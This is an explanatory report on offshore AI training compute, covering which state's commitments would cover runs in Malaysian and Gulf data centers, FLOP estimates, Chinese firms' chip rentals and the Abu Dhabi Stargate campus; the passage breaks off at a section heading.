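# Offshore AI training in Gulf and Southeast Asian data centers, and which state's commitments would cover it

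## What is offshore training compute, and what would it mean for a state to answer for it?

Offshore training compute is computing capacity that a company uses to train an AI model outside its home state. Chinese companies train on rented Nvidia chips in Malaysia and nearby states, and US companies are taking capacity in large campuses in the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia. The same training run is then connected to the government of the state where the data center stands, the government of the state where the company has its headquarters, and perhaps a third government where the owner of the chips is based. If states ever promised each other to report or evaluate large training runs, they would have to agree which of these governments the promise binds. No treaty in force contains such a promise. The United States already regulates part of this activity from outside through a rule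 on remote access to advanced chips, which took effect in November 2026. The rule comes from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that writes and enforces US export controls.

### Why training can happen far from the developer's offices

The developer is the company that designs and runs the training and keeps the resulting model. To train a large model, it passes data through the model in batches, measures the error and adjusts the model's numerical parameters, repeating this for weeks or months. This takes many specialised chips with fast links between them, electricity to run and cool them, training data, and engineers. *The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024) found that chips and staff were the largest expenses for models such as GPT-4 and Gemini, and that the cost of the most compute-intensive runs had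 grown about 2.4-fold a year since 2016.

Only the chips and the electricity tie a training run to a place. Training data are files, which the developer can send over a network or ship on disks. Engineers on another continent can log in to start the run, monitor it and restart it when hardware fails. The finished model is also a file that the developer can copy home. The people on site keep the power, cooling and servers working, and they don't need to know anything about the model.

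Tan (2026), in *The Geopolitical Debates Over Controlling Cloud Compute*, judges rented cloud capacity "more than sufficient" for training frontier models. He thinks customers still need to have the chips themselves for uses like autonomous weapons and real-time battlefield decisions. BIS (2026) gave a similar reason for its rule, saying that cloud computing has made it increasingly possible to reach advanced American computing power through data centers in third countries. The rule does not define "remote access". The law firm WilmerHale, in *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), explains that the term ordinarily means using the computing power of chips in another company's data center, typically by renting it, without ever receiving the hardware.

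A training run can also span more than one building. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI computing, describes in *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?* how a run could be spread across several regions to draw on more than one power supply, if the links between the sites have enough bandwidth. If a border ran between the sites, the run would have two host states, meaning the states where its data centers are located.

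### Who takes part

Up to seven parties can have a hand in one run, and each may belong to a different state.

- The landowner holds the site and sometimes the building.
- The operator runs the data center or the cloud service in it.
- The chip owner holds legal title to the chips.
- The tenant rents space or computing capacity from the operator.
- The developer trains the model and keeps it.
- The ultimate parent is the company at the top of a chain of ownership. Any of the others may have one, but the developer's matters most here.
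- The chip maker designed and sold the chips, and usually has nothing to do with the run.

One company often fills several of these roles. Google fills nearly all of them when it trains on its own chips in its own data center. In Oracle's business, the roles are divided among several companies. Epoch AI's *Methodology*, which explains how the institute estimates who owns the world's AI chips, reports that Oracle leases its data centers and spends the "vast majority" of its capital budget on computing equipment. A landlord therefore owns the building, Oracle operates the data center and owns the chips, Nvidia made most of those chips, and a customer such as OpenAI uses them to develop models.

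In co-location, by contrast, a facility leases out space, power and cooling for other companies' servers, as Tan describes it, so the operator may own none of the chips and the tenant may own all of them. But a tenant may also rent its chips, and it may be an intermediary that leases the capacity to someone else rather than the developer. The US rule covers computing power that a company receives through an intermediary, according to the National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). Sales records do not reliably show who owns the chips, since Nvidia often sells through server manufacturers and distributors, as Epoch AI points out.

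### How to measure a run

One FLOP is a single arithmetic operation on decimal numbers, such as an addition or a multiplication. The size of a training run is the total number of such operations, and anyone who knows the hardware can estimate it:

size of the run (FLOP) = number of chips × operations per second per chip × utilization × seconds

The second factor is the chip's peak speed. Utilization is the share of that peak the run achieves. Epoch AI's *Estimation* puts it at around 30 to 50 percent for large distributed runs, because chips spend time waiting for memory and for each other. It gives the example of ImageGPT, an old model whose developer reported about 2,500 chip-days on Nvidia's V100. That chip can perform 125 trillion operations per second and a day has 86,400 seconds, so at 30 percent utilization the run used about 8.1 × 10^21 FLOP.

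A run of 10^26 FLOP is about twelve thousand times larger. Nvidia's H100, a 2022 chip that is still a common reference point, has a peak of about 989 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers. At 40 percent utilization, 10^26 FLOP takes roughly 2.9 million chip-days, or 32,500 H100s running for 90 days. Finishing in the same time would take about 43,000 chips at 30 percent utilization and about 26,000 at 50 percent.

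Training compute can also be calculated from the model's design. For the usual kind of language model, the total number of operations is about six times the number of parameters times the number of tokens (word fragments) processed in training. Epoch AI prefers this method where the details are known, because it doesn't require guessing utilization. But the developer keeps the design secret. An operator can count chips and hours, and without the developer's help a host state would probably have to work from the same facts. Outside estimates can be very rough. Epoch AI gives GPT-4, whose figure rests partly on second-hand reports, as an example of its "speculative" category, for which it allows an error of a factor of 31 in either direction. An error that large could make it impossible to tell whether a run crossed a threshold.

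The electric power a site draws, in megawatts, is often the only number a company announces. Epoch AI estimates power from chip counts by multiplying each chip's rated draw (700 watts for an H100) by 1.82 to cover the rest of the server, then by 1.08 to cover cooling and other losses in the building. That gives nearly 1.4 kilowatts per H100, so the 32,500 chips in the example draw about 45 megawatts. The 1.08 is based on Google's figures for its own data centers, and a less efficient site would need more power. A one-gigawatt (1,000-megawatt) campus could power about 727,000 H100s, which would pass 10^26 FLOP in about four days if they all worked on one run at 40 percent utilization. Newer chips do more work per watt, so the same run would take less time. Megawatts show only what a campus's owner could train there, because many campuses will use much of their power to serve finished models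 to users.

Data centers hold different kinds of chips, so analysts often express their total capacity in H100-equivalents, the number of H100s that would have the same computing speed.

US export rules use another unit, total processing performance (TPP), which is a chip's peak speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the bit length of the operation. An H100's TPP is 989 × 16, or about 15,800. Because of the multiplication, a chip that handles 8-bit numbers twice as fast as 16-bit ones has roughly the same TPP at either length.

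TPP is an indirect measure of training speed, so two clusters with equal TPP can take quite different times to train the same model. It is calculated from peak performance, which vendors quote for ideal conditions, and *FLOP, FLOPs, FLOPS, IsoFLOP* (2026), a guide to compute accounting, notes that real workloads run well below that peak. TPP also leaves out memory and the links between chips, which affect training speed. The guide gives the example of a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its parameters for each token, so the arithmetic grows with the parameters in use, while the demand on memory and bandwidth grows with all of them.

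TPP also doesn't account for how long the chips run. According to the National Law Review, the threshold in the US remote-access rule is 12 million TPP. That is about 760 H100s, which at 40 percent utilization would need more than ten years to perform 10^26 FLOP. The rule can therefore cover customers whose training runs are far smaller than that.

### A hypothetical commitment, and three rules for assigning it

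Suppose that each state in a group promised to tell the others about every planned training run above 10^26 FLOP that it answers for, and to evaluate each run before training begins. This would be a national commitment, meaning a state's international promise about the AI development it answers for. Because no model would exist yet, the state could evaluate only the plan, by assessing how capable the model is likely to be and what safeguards the developer has in place.

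The threshold of 10^26 FLOP is a round number, but it separates the largest training runs from the rest. GPT-4, which Epoch AI estimates used around 2 × 10^25 FLOP, would have fallen below it. The first model in Epoch AI's data with an estimate above the threshold was xAI's Grok-3, released in February 2025. Epoch AI projects around 30 such models by the start of 2027 and more than 200 by the start of 2030. The true number of runs is probably higher, because Epoch AI counts only notable models that a developer has announced and whose compute it can estimate.

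The phrase "for which it answers" is difficult to apply because different rules can assign the same training run to different states. Under a territorial rule, the host state answers for the run. Under a company-nationality rule, the developer's home state answers, wherever the training takes place. Under a chip-ownership rule, the chip owner's home state answers. None of these rules gives a role to the chip maker's state. The United States nonetheless claims chip-origin jurisdiction, meaning legal power over chips abroad because they were made with its technology, whoever owns them now.

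If a developer from state A trains a model in state B on chips owned by a company from state C, which state, if any, must answer for the training depends on the rule for assigning responsibility and on which of the three states have made the commitment.

| States with the commitment | Territorial rule | Company-nationality rule | Chip-ownership rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| A only | Nobody answers | A answers | Nobody answers |
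| B only | B answers | Nobody answers | Nobody answers |
| C only | Nobody answers | Nobody answers | C answers |
| A and B | B answers | A answers | Nobody answers |
| A, B and C | B answers | A answers | C answers |

A coverage gap is a training run for which no state with a commitment answers. Double coverage occurs when two or more states with commitments answer for the same run. It does not appear in the table because every state there follows the same rule and the run has one host, one developer and one chip owner. It can easily occur once states choose their own rules. If A follows the company-nationality rule and B the territorial rule, both answer. If they swap rules, neither does, even though both have made the commitment, and there is a coverage gap unless C answers for the run.

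### The power to make rules and the power to enforce them

A state that answers for a run needs some legal power over it, and international law treats two kinds of power very differently. Kamminga (2020), in *Extraterritoriality*, an encyclopedia entry on what states may do beyond their borders, distinguishes the authority to lay down rules from the authority to ensure compliance with them. (There is a third, the authority of courts to decide disputes, which matters less here.)

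The distinction goes back to the *Lotus* case of 1927. A French ship and a Turkish ship had collided on the high seas, killing Turks, and France objected when Turkey put the French officer on trial. The Permanent Court of International Justice held that a state may not exercise its power on another state's territory unless some rule permits it. The Court gave states much more freedom to apply their own law, at home, to events abroad. Some of its wording suggests that they may do so whenever nothing forbids it. Kamminga and Ryngaert, in *International jurisdiction law*, agree that state practice does not go that far, and that a state needs a real connection to the conduct it regulates.

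Nationality is one such connection, and Kamminga confirms that it extends to companies. A state may therefore tell its own developers what they must do before they train a model abroad. Its authority over their foreign subsidiaries is less secure. Ryngaert records that the United States applies some of its sanctions rules to foreign firms controlled by US nationals, and that other states have protested. Chip ownership is also an awkward basis, because it is not on either scholar's list of standard grounds. The chip owner's state would most naturally rely on the owner's nationality, but the owner is not the company that does the training. The state could require the owner to write conditions into the rental contract, but it would need some other connection to command a foreign developer directly.

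Enforcement abroad is much simpler. It is unlawful without the host state's consent, Kamminga writes, because it violates the host's territorial integrity. Ryngaert counts inspecting facilities and seizing evidence as enforcement, so the developer's home state would need Malaysia's agreement to send officials into a data center there to count chips or take away the logs. In practice, even the United States, whose laws reach far beyond its borders, needs the acquiescence, consent or, preferably, help of local authorities to conduct criminal investigations in another country, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Extraterritorial Application of American Criminal Law* (2016).

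The home state can still act within its own borders by fining the developer or ordering its managers to report. It is unsettled whether it can order them to hand over records from servers abroad, such as training logs on a foreign cluster. Ryngaert finds that a growing number of mostly Western states issue such orders or plan to, but that the practice is not general enough to show that international law allows it. A host state that objects can pass a blocking statute, which forbids companies to comply with a foreign state's measures. Kamminga cites a British act of 1980 and an EU regulation of 1996, both responses to US legislation.

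Host states can consent in advance by treaty, and a commitment on training runs could include that consent. The commitment would also have to specify which state answers for a run, because general international law does not. The grounds of jurisdiction have no formal ranking, as Ryngaert notes, and several states can have a good claim to regulate the same conduct. Most of those grounds also only permit a state to act, but a treaty can require it to. The UN Convention against Torture obliges its parties to establish jurisdiction over torture by their nationals abroad, whereas the UN Convention against Corruption generally leaves jurisdiction over nationals optional.

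## What is known about Chinese training on rented chips in Southeast Asia?

Most of the evidence that Chinese companies train AI models on rented Nvidia chips in Southeast Asia comes from news reports that rely mostly on unnamed sources. Corporate records, official statements and estimates by research groups add some detail. The reports agree on the basic arrangement. A Chinese developer pays to use chips that are housed in a data center in Malaysia or a nearby country and usually owned by a company based outside China. Until November 2026, US export rules restricted where companies could ship the chips but generally not who could rent them, so the parties could present these deals as legal. It is much harder to find out who controls each company involved, how much computing capacity there is, and how much of it is used for training.

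### The suitcases of March 2025

The most detailed account comes from Raffaele Huang and Liza Lin of the Wall Street Journal, who withheld the name of the Chinese developer involved. They report that four of its engineers flew from Beijing to Malaysia in early March 2025, each with 15 hard drives in a suitcase. The drives held 80 terabytes of spreadsheets, images and video clips for training a model. Their employer had rented about 300 servers with advanced Nvidia chips at a Malaysian data center. The engineers loaded the data onto the servers, planning to build the model there and take it home.

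They carried the data by hand because sending 80 terabytes over the internet could have taken months (about 74 days at 100 megabits per second). Before the trip, engineers in China had spent more than eight weeks preparing the data and adjusting the training program, since major changes would be hard to make once the data had left the country. The year before, the team had packed all its drives in one suitcase, but this time it spread them over four to avoid suspicion at Malaysian customs. The engineers later returned to China with several hundred gigabytes of results, including the model's parameters.

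The company had first used the same data center in July 2024, through a subsidiary in Singapore. Nvidia and its vendors then began to audit users of their chips more strictly. Late that year, the data center asked the company to work through a Malaysian entity instead, which both sides thought might attract less scrutiny. The company registered one in Kuala Lumpur, with three Malaysian citizens as directors and an offshore holding company as its parent.

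Huang and Lin learned about the trip from people involved in the preparations, and they got the names of the directors and the parent company from a corporate registry document. That document is stronger evidence for the corporate chain than anything the article offers for the technical details. It also shows how little a rental contract might reveal. A Malaysian official reading the contract could have found a Malaysian company, with Malaysian directors, renting servers in Malaysia, even though the engineers, the data and the finished model all belonged to a developer in China.

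Huang and Lin did not report the type of chip or the length of the run. If each server held eight H100s, a common configuration, the 300 servers contained 2,400 chips. At 40 percent utilization, they could have performed about 7.4 × 10^24 FLOP in 90 days, around 7 percent of the 10^26 FLOP in the hypothetical commitment. But the cluster would have been about three times the size at which the US remote-access rule now applies.

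The same article gives two more examples. A Beijing technology firm took over a lease for 200 AI servers that a Malaysian data center had set aside for an American cloud company. Adam Ooi, a director of a Malaysian family office, put $5 million into a fund that buys AI servers and leases them out. The fund's manager found customers in China, Singapore and Indonesia, then bought hundreds of Nvidia servers for a data center in Malaysia. In such a deal, an investment fund owns the chips, and its investors may know nothing about the models that customers train on them.

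### Alibaba and ByteDance

In November 2025, the Financial Times reported that two of China's largest AI developers were training their latest language models in countries such as Singapore and Malaysia, citing people with direct knowledge of the deployments. The developers were Alibaba, which makes the Qwen models, and ByteDance, which owns TikTok and makes the Doubao models. *Alibaba and ByteDance are moving AI training offshore* (Jacobs) reports that these sources had seen a steady shift abroad since April 2025, when the United States tightened controls on the H20, a chip Nvidia designed for the Chinese market.

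The two companies leased capacity from operators outside China that owned the facilities. An executive at a Singapore data center called this "an obvious choice" for Chinese customers who wanted the best hardware and a legal way to use it. He had a commercial reason to say so, but the US rule that would have restricted such leasing was no longer in force.

The sources said that portions of the large training runs were done offshore, so the companies may have done the rest in China. A commitment that counts a run's total FLOP would need to specify how much of a divided run each host state is responsible for. The report also didn't give the number of chips or the size of any run, so it is unclear whether the offshore portions alone would have reached 10^26 FLOP.

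The exception was DeepSeek, which had bought enough Nvidia chips before the export bans to keep training in China, people familiar with its operations told the newspaper. It was also working with Huawei, China's main designer of AI chips, on hardware for later models. By November 2026, DeepSeek was training its next flagship, V5, on Huawei's chips, according to *China's AI Firms Are Addicted to Nvidia Chips*, a Wall Street Journal article carried by Hindustan Times. Chinese companies therefore differ in how much they need foreign data centers, and better domestic chips could reduce that need.

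### ByteDance and Aolani Cloud

ByteDance's arrangement with Aolani Cloud is the largest single deal in Malaysia with a published chip count and a named customer and operator. The Wall Street Journal reported in March 2026 that the two companies were planning to deploy about 500 Nvidia computing systems there, containing about 36,000 B200 chips in total. The B200 is part of the Blackwell generation, which the United States does not allow Nvidia to sell to China. The hardware would probably cost more than $2.5 billion, according to The Decoder's *Bytedance secures access to Nvidia Blackwell cluster in Malaysia*.

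A group of investors including the Singapore venture-capital firm K3 Ventures founded Aolani in late 2023. Its holding company is in the Cayman Islands, and the Journal later described the business as based in Singapore. Aolani would own and operate the new cluster, and Aivres would supply the servers, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's ByteDance to access 36,000 Blackwell GPU cluster through Malaysia cloud operator*. Aivres is the US arm of the Chinese server maker Inspur, according to *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead*, an analysis in ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology and policy. The deal thus involves a host state (Malaysia), a developer's home state (China) and a chip owner that could count as Caymanian or Singaporean, depending on whether one looks at its holding company or its offices.

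The companies say the deal is legal. Aolani told the Journal that it follows all applicable export rules and that its customers neither own the chips nor have any claim over them. Nvidia said the export rules deliberately allow companies to build and run clouds outside controlled countries, and that it vets every cloud partner before shipping it products. Tom's Hardware checked the two main US lists of restricted companies and military users and did not find ByteDance on either. These statements predate the remote-access rule, which changed the legal position in November 2026. An Aolani spokesman then said the company was working to remain compliant.

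It is less clear how much of the cluster exists. Aolani had leased H100 servers to ByteDance in Malaysia since February 2025, but in March 2026 it had only about $100 million worth of hardware, 4% of the planned investment. Initial payments for the new systems had reportedly been made, but the source of the remaining money was uncertain. In November, a person familiar with the matter told the Journal that bankers were reassessing their plans to finance Aolani's purchase of Nvidia chips for ByteDance. If so, Aolani had not yet bought at least some of the chips.

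The planned cluster can nevertheless serve to show what a deal of this size makes possible. A B200 performs about 2.25 × 10^15 operations per second on 16-bit numbers, and 90 days have about 7.8 million seconds. At 40 percent utilization:

36,000 chips × 2.25 × 10^15 operations per second × 0.4 × 7.8 × 10^6 seconds ≈ 2.5 × 10^26 FLOP

This is the planned cluster's capacity, not the size of a reported training run. It is two and a half times the threshold of 10^26 FLOP, which the full cluster would pass in about 36 days. The 90-day total would be about 1.9 × 10^26 FLOP at 30 percent utilization and 3.1 × 10^26 at 50 percent, both above the threshold. How ByteDance divides the chips matters more, because it planned to use them both for research and development outside China and to serve customers worldwide. If half the chips served customers, the other half would need about 71 days to reach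 the threshold.

By the same arithmetic, about 14,300 B200s are enough for a run of 10^26 FLOP in 90 days, so any lease of that size or larger could fall under the hypothetical commitment.

### Oracle's sites, and deals in Indonesia, Thailand and Japan

Some of the capacity belongs to American companies. ByteDance reportedly uses an Oracle cluster in Johor, the Malaysian state next to Singapore. That cluster was the largest source of uncertainty in ChinaTalk's April 2026 estimate of China's computing power, *How Much Compute Does China Have?*. Oracle also has a site on Batam, an Indonesian island close to Singapore. ChinaTalk infers that the tenants there are probably Chinese, but neither Oracle nor a tenant has confirmed this to the newsletter. Oracle usually rents its buildings and owns the chips. If it does so at these sites, a rule based on chip ownership would place the training under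 the commitments of the United States rather than those of the Cayman Islands or Singapore.

Tencent, another large Chinese technology company, reportedly agreed to lease 100,000 chips from Oracle for five years. ChinaTalk reports that Oracle cancelled the lease in early November 2026 after US officials expressed concern. Even if the chips had all been H100s, they could have performed about 3 × 10^26 FLOP in 90 days.

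The Wall Street Journal reported in March 2026 that ByteDance had also held talks about using more than 7,000 B200s at a data center in Indonesia. A cluster of 7,000 would need about six months to reach 10^26 FLOP at 40 percent utilization. The Journal reported in November that Chinese labs had trained models at data centers in places like Malaysia and Indonesia, but it did not say that the ByteDance deal had gone ahead.

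CFR (the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank) reports that the White House said in 2026 that Moonshot, a Chinese AI startup, had trained its Kimi K3 model on banned US chips in Thailand. The US government may have intelligence that journalists lack, but it was also accusing a foreign competitor of copying American models, which gave it a political interest in the claim. *United States vs China* (Heffernan, 2026) reports that China's embassy called the accusations entirely unfounded. Moonshot's own denial, reported in Lin's *US Curbs On Overseas Computing Could Delay Flagship Chinese SI Models*, concerned the copying rather than the chips, and attributed K3's improvements to changes in the model's architecture. "Banned" could mean that an operator had imported the chips into Thailand illegally, or that it had bought them legally but nobody was allowed to ship them to China.

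Tencent has a deal with the same structure in Japan, outside the region. In December 2025, it agreed to pay $1.2 billion for access to 15,000 B200s through a Japanese cloud provider, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2026). That many chips is just enough for a training run of 10^26 FLOP in 90 days. Carnegie also reports that Chinese customers had reserved much of the new capacity in Southeast Asia on contracts of five to seven years. Such contracts outlast several generations of models, and one signed before a state made any commitment could still be running years afterward.

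Chinese AI developers have also tried to own the chips they use in the region instead of renting them. The US House of Representatives disclosed in November 2026 that ByteDance and Alibaba had applied for 1.12 million Nvidia H200s for their own data centers in Malaysia, Indonesia and Thailand. BIS returned all the applications without acting on them. ChinaTalk calculates that approval would have roughly doubled the computing power available to Chinese companies abroad.

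### Megaspeed, and why smuggling is a separate matter

Smuggling and rental both give Chinese developers access to restricted chips, but only rental produces offshore training. Smugglers move the chips into China, in breach of US export law. If a Chinese company then trains on them, China is both the host state and the developer's home state, so there is no question of which state is responsible. In July 2025, Malaysia introduced a permit requirement for moving US chips onward. The requirement addresses smuggling and doesn't affect customers who use the chips in Malaysia.

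The same company can do both, as the accusations against Megaspeed illustrate. Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, has reportedly bought at least $7.5 billion worth of Nvidia chips. According to ChinaTalk, it was at one point due to rent 68.4 megawatts of capacity in Malaysia from the data center company Bridge, enough to power about 50,000 H100s. People familiar with the situation told the Wall Street Journal that Megaspeed had built data centers in Southeast Asia and arranged for billions of dollars' worth of chips to go to China. The US Commerce and Justice Departments have confirmed a criminal investigation. Megaspeed denies illegally diverting chips to China, according to The Business Times' *Chinese AI firms rush to secure Nvidia chip capacity*.

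Singapore business filings reviewed by Reuters show that an Alibaba subsidiary, Apex Enterprise Solutions, financed Speedmatrix, a Malaysian company with links to Megaspeed. A Chinese technology company can therefore have a stake in offshore capacity without appearing as the tenant or the chip owner, though the financing does not prove that Alibaba trained models on Speedmatrix's servers or used them at all.

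In a separate case, US prosecutors charged a co-founder of Super Micro Computer, an American server maker, and two others in March 2026 with conspiring to divert Nvidia servers to China. Prosecutors say a company in Southeast Asia bought about $2.5 billion of servers and that a substantial portion ended up in China. No court has convicted the defendants. In import records, such a purchase looks much like one by a company that intends to run a cloud service in Malaysia, so analysts can't use import figures to tell rental from smuggling.

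Will DePue, a former OpenAI employee, found signs in six leading models that the four Chinese labs behind them had used Blackwell chips. This evidence cannot show whether the labs rented the chips or used smuggled ones.

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents were smuggled through 2025, with a median of 660,000. Indictments and press investigations account for nearly 300,000 of these, and the rest is an allowance for undetected smuggling. ChinaTalk's median estimate is about 452,000, and a single new criminal case had raised its figure for 2025 from 240,000 to 312,000.

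### Do the companies train there, or serve users?

The same chips can train a model or run it for users, and outsiders can rarely tell from a lease which use a customer intends. A commitment on training runs would cover only the training.

According to ServerNews' *Alibaba и ByteDance натренировались тренировать передовые ИИ-модели в ЦОД Юго-Восточной Азии*, a Russian account of a 2025 Financial Times report, Chinese companies trained AI models in Southeast Asian data centers and also used data centers there to serve customers outside China. Most of the companies preferred Nvidia chips for training but increasingly used Chinese chips to run finished models. They had to adapt models for Chinese customers in China, because the country prohibits companies from taking personal data abroad.

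DayOne runs the two largest Johor sites on ChinaTalk's list. It gets 69 percent of its revenue from a customer it describes only as a global technology company with a leading short-video platform. ChinaTalk takes this to be ByteDance. Such a company needs computing power to recommend videos and run chatbots as well as to train models, so a site could be used for all three. The revenue figure doesn't show how much of the revenue comes from training.

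ChinaTalk's April article questioned whether Chinese companies could use rented chips for large-scale training, because of latency, the delay in sending data over long distances. This objection is weak because chips exchange data mostly with each other during training, inside the building, so the delay between Johor and Beijing hardly matters. The engineers of March 2025 had already avoided the slow long-distance transfer by carrying their data on a plane. A reader commented that China's restrictions on exporting user data were the more likely obstacle. ChinaTalk's November 2026 analysis no longer relies on the latency argument and counts rented clusters as a large part of the computing power available to Chinese labs for their most advanced models.

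Recent delays offer some indirect evidence. After the US rule came into force, sources told Reuters that Zhipu, another Chinese developer, was behind schedule with its GLM-5.5 model, and one of them said the restrictions could push the release into 2027. A person familiar with Moonshot's operations said the gap between its major releases could grow from about six months to more than a year if it lost all its overseas capacity. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told Lin that the restrictions would mainly affect pretraining, the long first stage that gives a model its basic abilities and takes a great deal of computing power. Paul Triolo, a consultant, named Moonshot and Alibaba as the developers that depend more heavily on foreign data centers.

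Companies can have reasons to blame a delay on US policy, and Zhipu's model was due in November, so the rule can't explain all of the delay. Still, the reports of training come from several sets of sources over more than a year, and they name most of the leading Chinese developers. They are much stronger evidence that large-scale offshore training happens than of what share of the rented chips it uses.

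### How much computing power do Chinese companies rent?

There is no public register of cloud customers, and none of the four largest American providers would tell ChinaTalk how much they rent to Chinese companies. Researchers therefore have to base their estimates on press reports, tender documents, company accounts and chip sales.

| Estimate | Quantity | Result |
|---|---|---|
| ChinaTalk, April 2026 | Chips that China can use remotely | About 1.03 million H100-equivalents (range 0.6 to 1.8 million) |
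| Cassia King, May 2026 | Chips that Chinese companies could be renting | 0.67 million to about 9 million H100-equivalents |
| Institute for Progress, October 2026 | Chips that China rents abroad | About 1 million H100-equivalents in 2026, 2.8 million by the end of 2027 |
| ChinaTalk, November 2026 | Rented chips that suit frontier training | About 1.2 million H100-equivalents |
| Natixis, November 2026 | Data center capacity with links to China in four Southeast Asian countries | 32 percent, at most 63 percent |

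ChinaTalk's April estimate adds up the computing power of known clusters that Chinese companies use abroad. It gives each cluster a range, which is narrow where someone had confirmed the number of chips and wide for sites like Oracle's in Johor, then adds a multiplier for undiscovered clusters. A computer simulation repeatedly drew values from all these ranges to produce the median and range in the table. The multiplier is a judgment about missing information, and simulation cannot make it more reliable. The median was more than a third of ChinaTalk's figure for all of China's AI computing power, 2.8 million H100-equivalents. In a companion article, ChinaTalk estimated the computing power that China's AI companies need for their workloads and arrived at almost the same total. This supports the total but provides little evidence about how much of it is abroad.

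*How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* (King, 2026) estimates that Chinese companies rent between 670,000 and about 9 million H100-equivalents. To get the upper limit, King started with the roughly 20 million H100-equivalents sold worldwide from 2022 to 2025. She subtracted sales to China and to companies that don't offer cloud services, which left about 16 million, then the chips that leading US labs use, which left about 11 million. After sorting through the remaining buyers, she concluded that about 9 million were available to rent. Chinese companies could have rented all of these only if every other customer had rented none, so the upper limit is a poor guide to the likely amount. The lower limit comes from deals that journalists have reported, and King thinks the actual number is probably close to it if those reports are accurate.

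The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, counted Chinese-made chips, legal imports, smuggled chips and foreign cloud capacity together. ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака*, which relays a South China Morning Post article, reports the institute's estimate of rented capacity as about 1 million H100-equivalents out of 4.6 million in 2026, rising to 2.8 million out of 8.8 million by the end of 2027. The Business Times' *US chip controls to hit Asean data centre boom* gives the rented share as 23 percent and 32 percent for those years and adds that Southeast Asia hosts about two-thirds of the rented capacity. The 2027 figure was forecast before the US rule, which was meant to prevent that growth.

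ChinaTalk's newer model estimates that rented chips make up about a fifth of China's total capacity and a third of the capacity suitable for training the most advanced models, meaning chips in clusters of more than 2,000. A larger share of the rented chips than of the Chinese-made ones is in clusters that large. The rented amount was above a million H100-equivalents in both the April and November estimates, while the newer shares imply a total for China of about 6 million, more than twice the April figure. The fall in the rented share of the total, from over a third to a fifth, therefore doesn't mean that Chinese companies were renting less.

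Three of these estimates put the rented amount at around one million H100-equivalents, and King's preferred figure is not far below. Their agreement provides only limited support for the figure because the researchers draw on much of the same evidence. King and ChinaTalk both use Epoch AI's chip sales data and the work of the same small group of investigative reporters. If those reporters missed a large lease, it would be absent from all the estimates, except where an author had included a guess for unreported leases.

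Data on individual sites suggest that the amount could be higher. By ChinaTalk's count of Epoch AI's data, sites in Johor and Batam with probable Chinese tenants added about 0.7 million H100-equivalents between January and October 2026 alone, as much as the Institute for Progress attributes to the whole region. Either the institute's figure is low or some of the new chips serve other customers. Three Johor sites, two of DayOne's and one of Bridge's, hold about 94 percent of the overseas computing power that Epoch AI tracks at sites with links to Chinese tenants. If the data are representative, Malaysia could cover most of this activity by regulating a few sites, though smaller sites are less likely to appear in the data.

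Natixis, a French investment bank, instead looked at all live data center capacity in Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand and Indonesia, including buildings that may contain no AI chips. It found that 32 percent of this capacity had a known owner or tenant linked to China. The figure rises to 63 percent if every unknown tenant is assumed to be Chinese, which means Natixis could not identify the tenant for nearly a third of the region's capacity. In Malaysia and Thailand, more than 45 percent of capacity has a link to China, compared with about 15 percent in Singapore.

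It is also unclear which owners count as "China-linked." DayOne and Bridge, both based in Singapore, together hold 35 percent of the region's capacity. Natixis includes them mainly because of their customers, since ByteDance is reportedly the largest tenant of each. Anyone drafting a rule based on company nationality would have to decide whether an operator's nationality can depend on its customers or only on its owners.

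All of these figures describe the market before or just as the United States intervened. In early November 2026, Chinese companies were trying to reserve more capacity abroad because they expected tighter rules, three people familiar with the matter told Reuters. Nvidia was restricting supply at the same time. *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China* (Downing, 2026) reports that Nvidia's partners faced a 51 percent non-Chinese quota. By the end of the month, the region had spare capacity, according to a Bloomberg report cited in Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat*. Some Chinese companies were already looking for data centers in the United States and Europe that they could use through local entities without obvious ties to China, industry insiders told the Wall Street Journal.

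## Who owns, runs and uses the AI campuses in the UAE and Saudi Arabia?

While the US government was trying to limit what Chinese companies could rent in Southeast Asia, it helped American companies obtain capacity in the Gulf. The largest project is a planned 5-gigawatt campus in Abu Dhabi, where the UAE company G42 is building the first gigawatt for OpenAI. In Saudi Arabia, the state-owned company Humain is building data centers and looking for foreign tenants. The companies have disclosed much more about these projects than anyone has about the rentals in Malaysia, but it is still unclear who owns the chips in Abu Dhabi. Little of the announced capacity was working in late 2026.

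### The campus and the cluster inside it

Presidents Mohamed bin Zayed and Donald Trump unveiled the UAE-US AI Campus in May 2025. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025) describes plans for 5 gigawatts of data centers on 10 square miles, powered by nuclear, solar and gas plants. At full capacity, the campus could use the equivalent of a quarter of the UAE's current electricity demand, according to Zanon's *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet* (2026).

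Stargate UAE is a 1-gigawatt cluster within the campus that will use Nvidia's GB300 systems. It is the first site outside the US for Stargate, the venture through which OpenAI, Oracle and the Japanese investor SoftBank build AI data centers. G42 has been looking for partners for the other 4 gigawatts. Semafor's *Massive Stargate UAE data center takes shape* (2025) reported advanced talks with Google, Microsoft and the chip makers AMD, Cerebras and Qualcomm. All three chip makers are American, so replacing Nvidia with one of them would probably not weaken the US claim to chip-origin jurisdiction.

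Some press reports use "first phase" to mean all of Stargate UAE, and others use it to mean only the first 200 megawatts. Zawya (2026) reported in June that officials expected a first phase of 500 megawatts to start before the end of the year. The 200-megawatt figure is much better supported. The partners have used it since 2025, and it matches the two 100-megawatt buildings that Khazna, G42's data center subsidiary, described in Khaleej Times' *Abu Dhabi's 5GW UAE-US AI Campus stays on track despite regional conflict* (2026). Zawya did not explain the other 300 megawatts, and it gave the wrong year for Trump's 2025 visit.

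### Who does what at Stargate UAE

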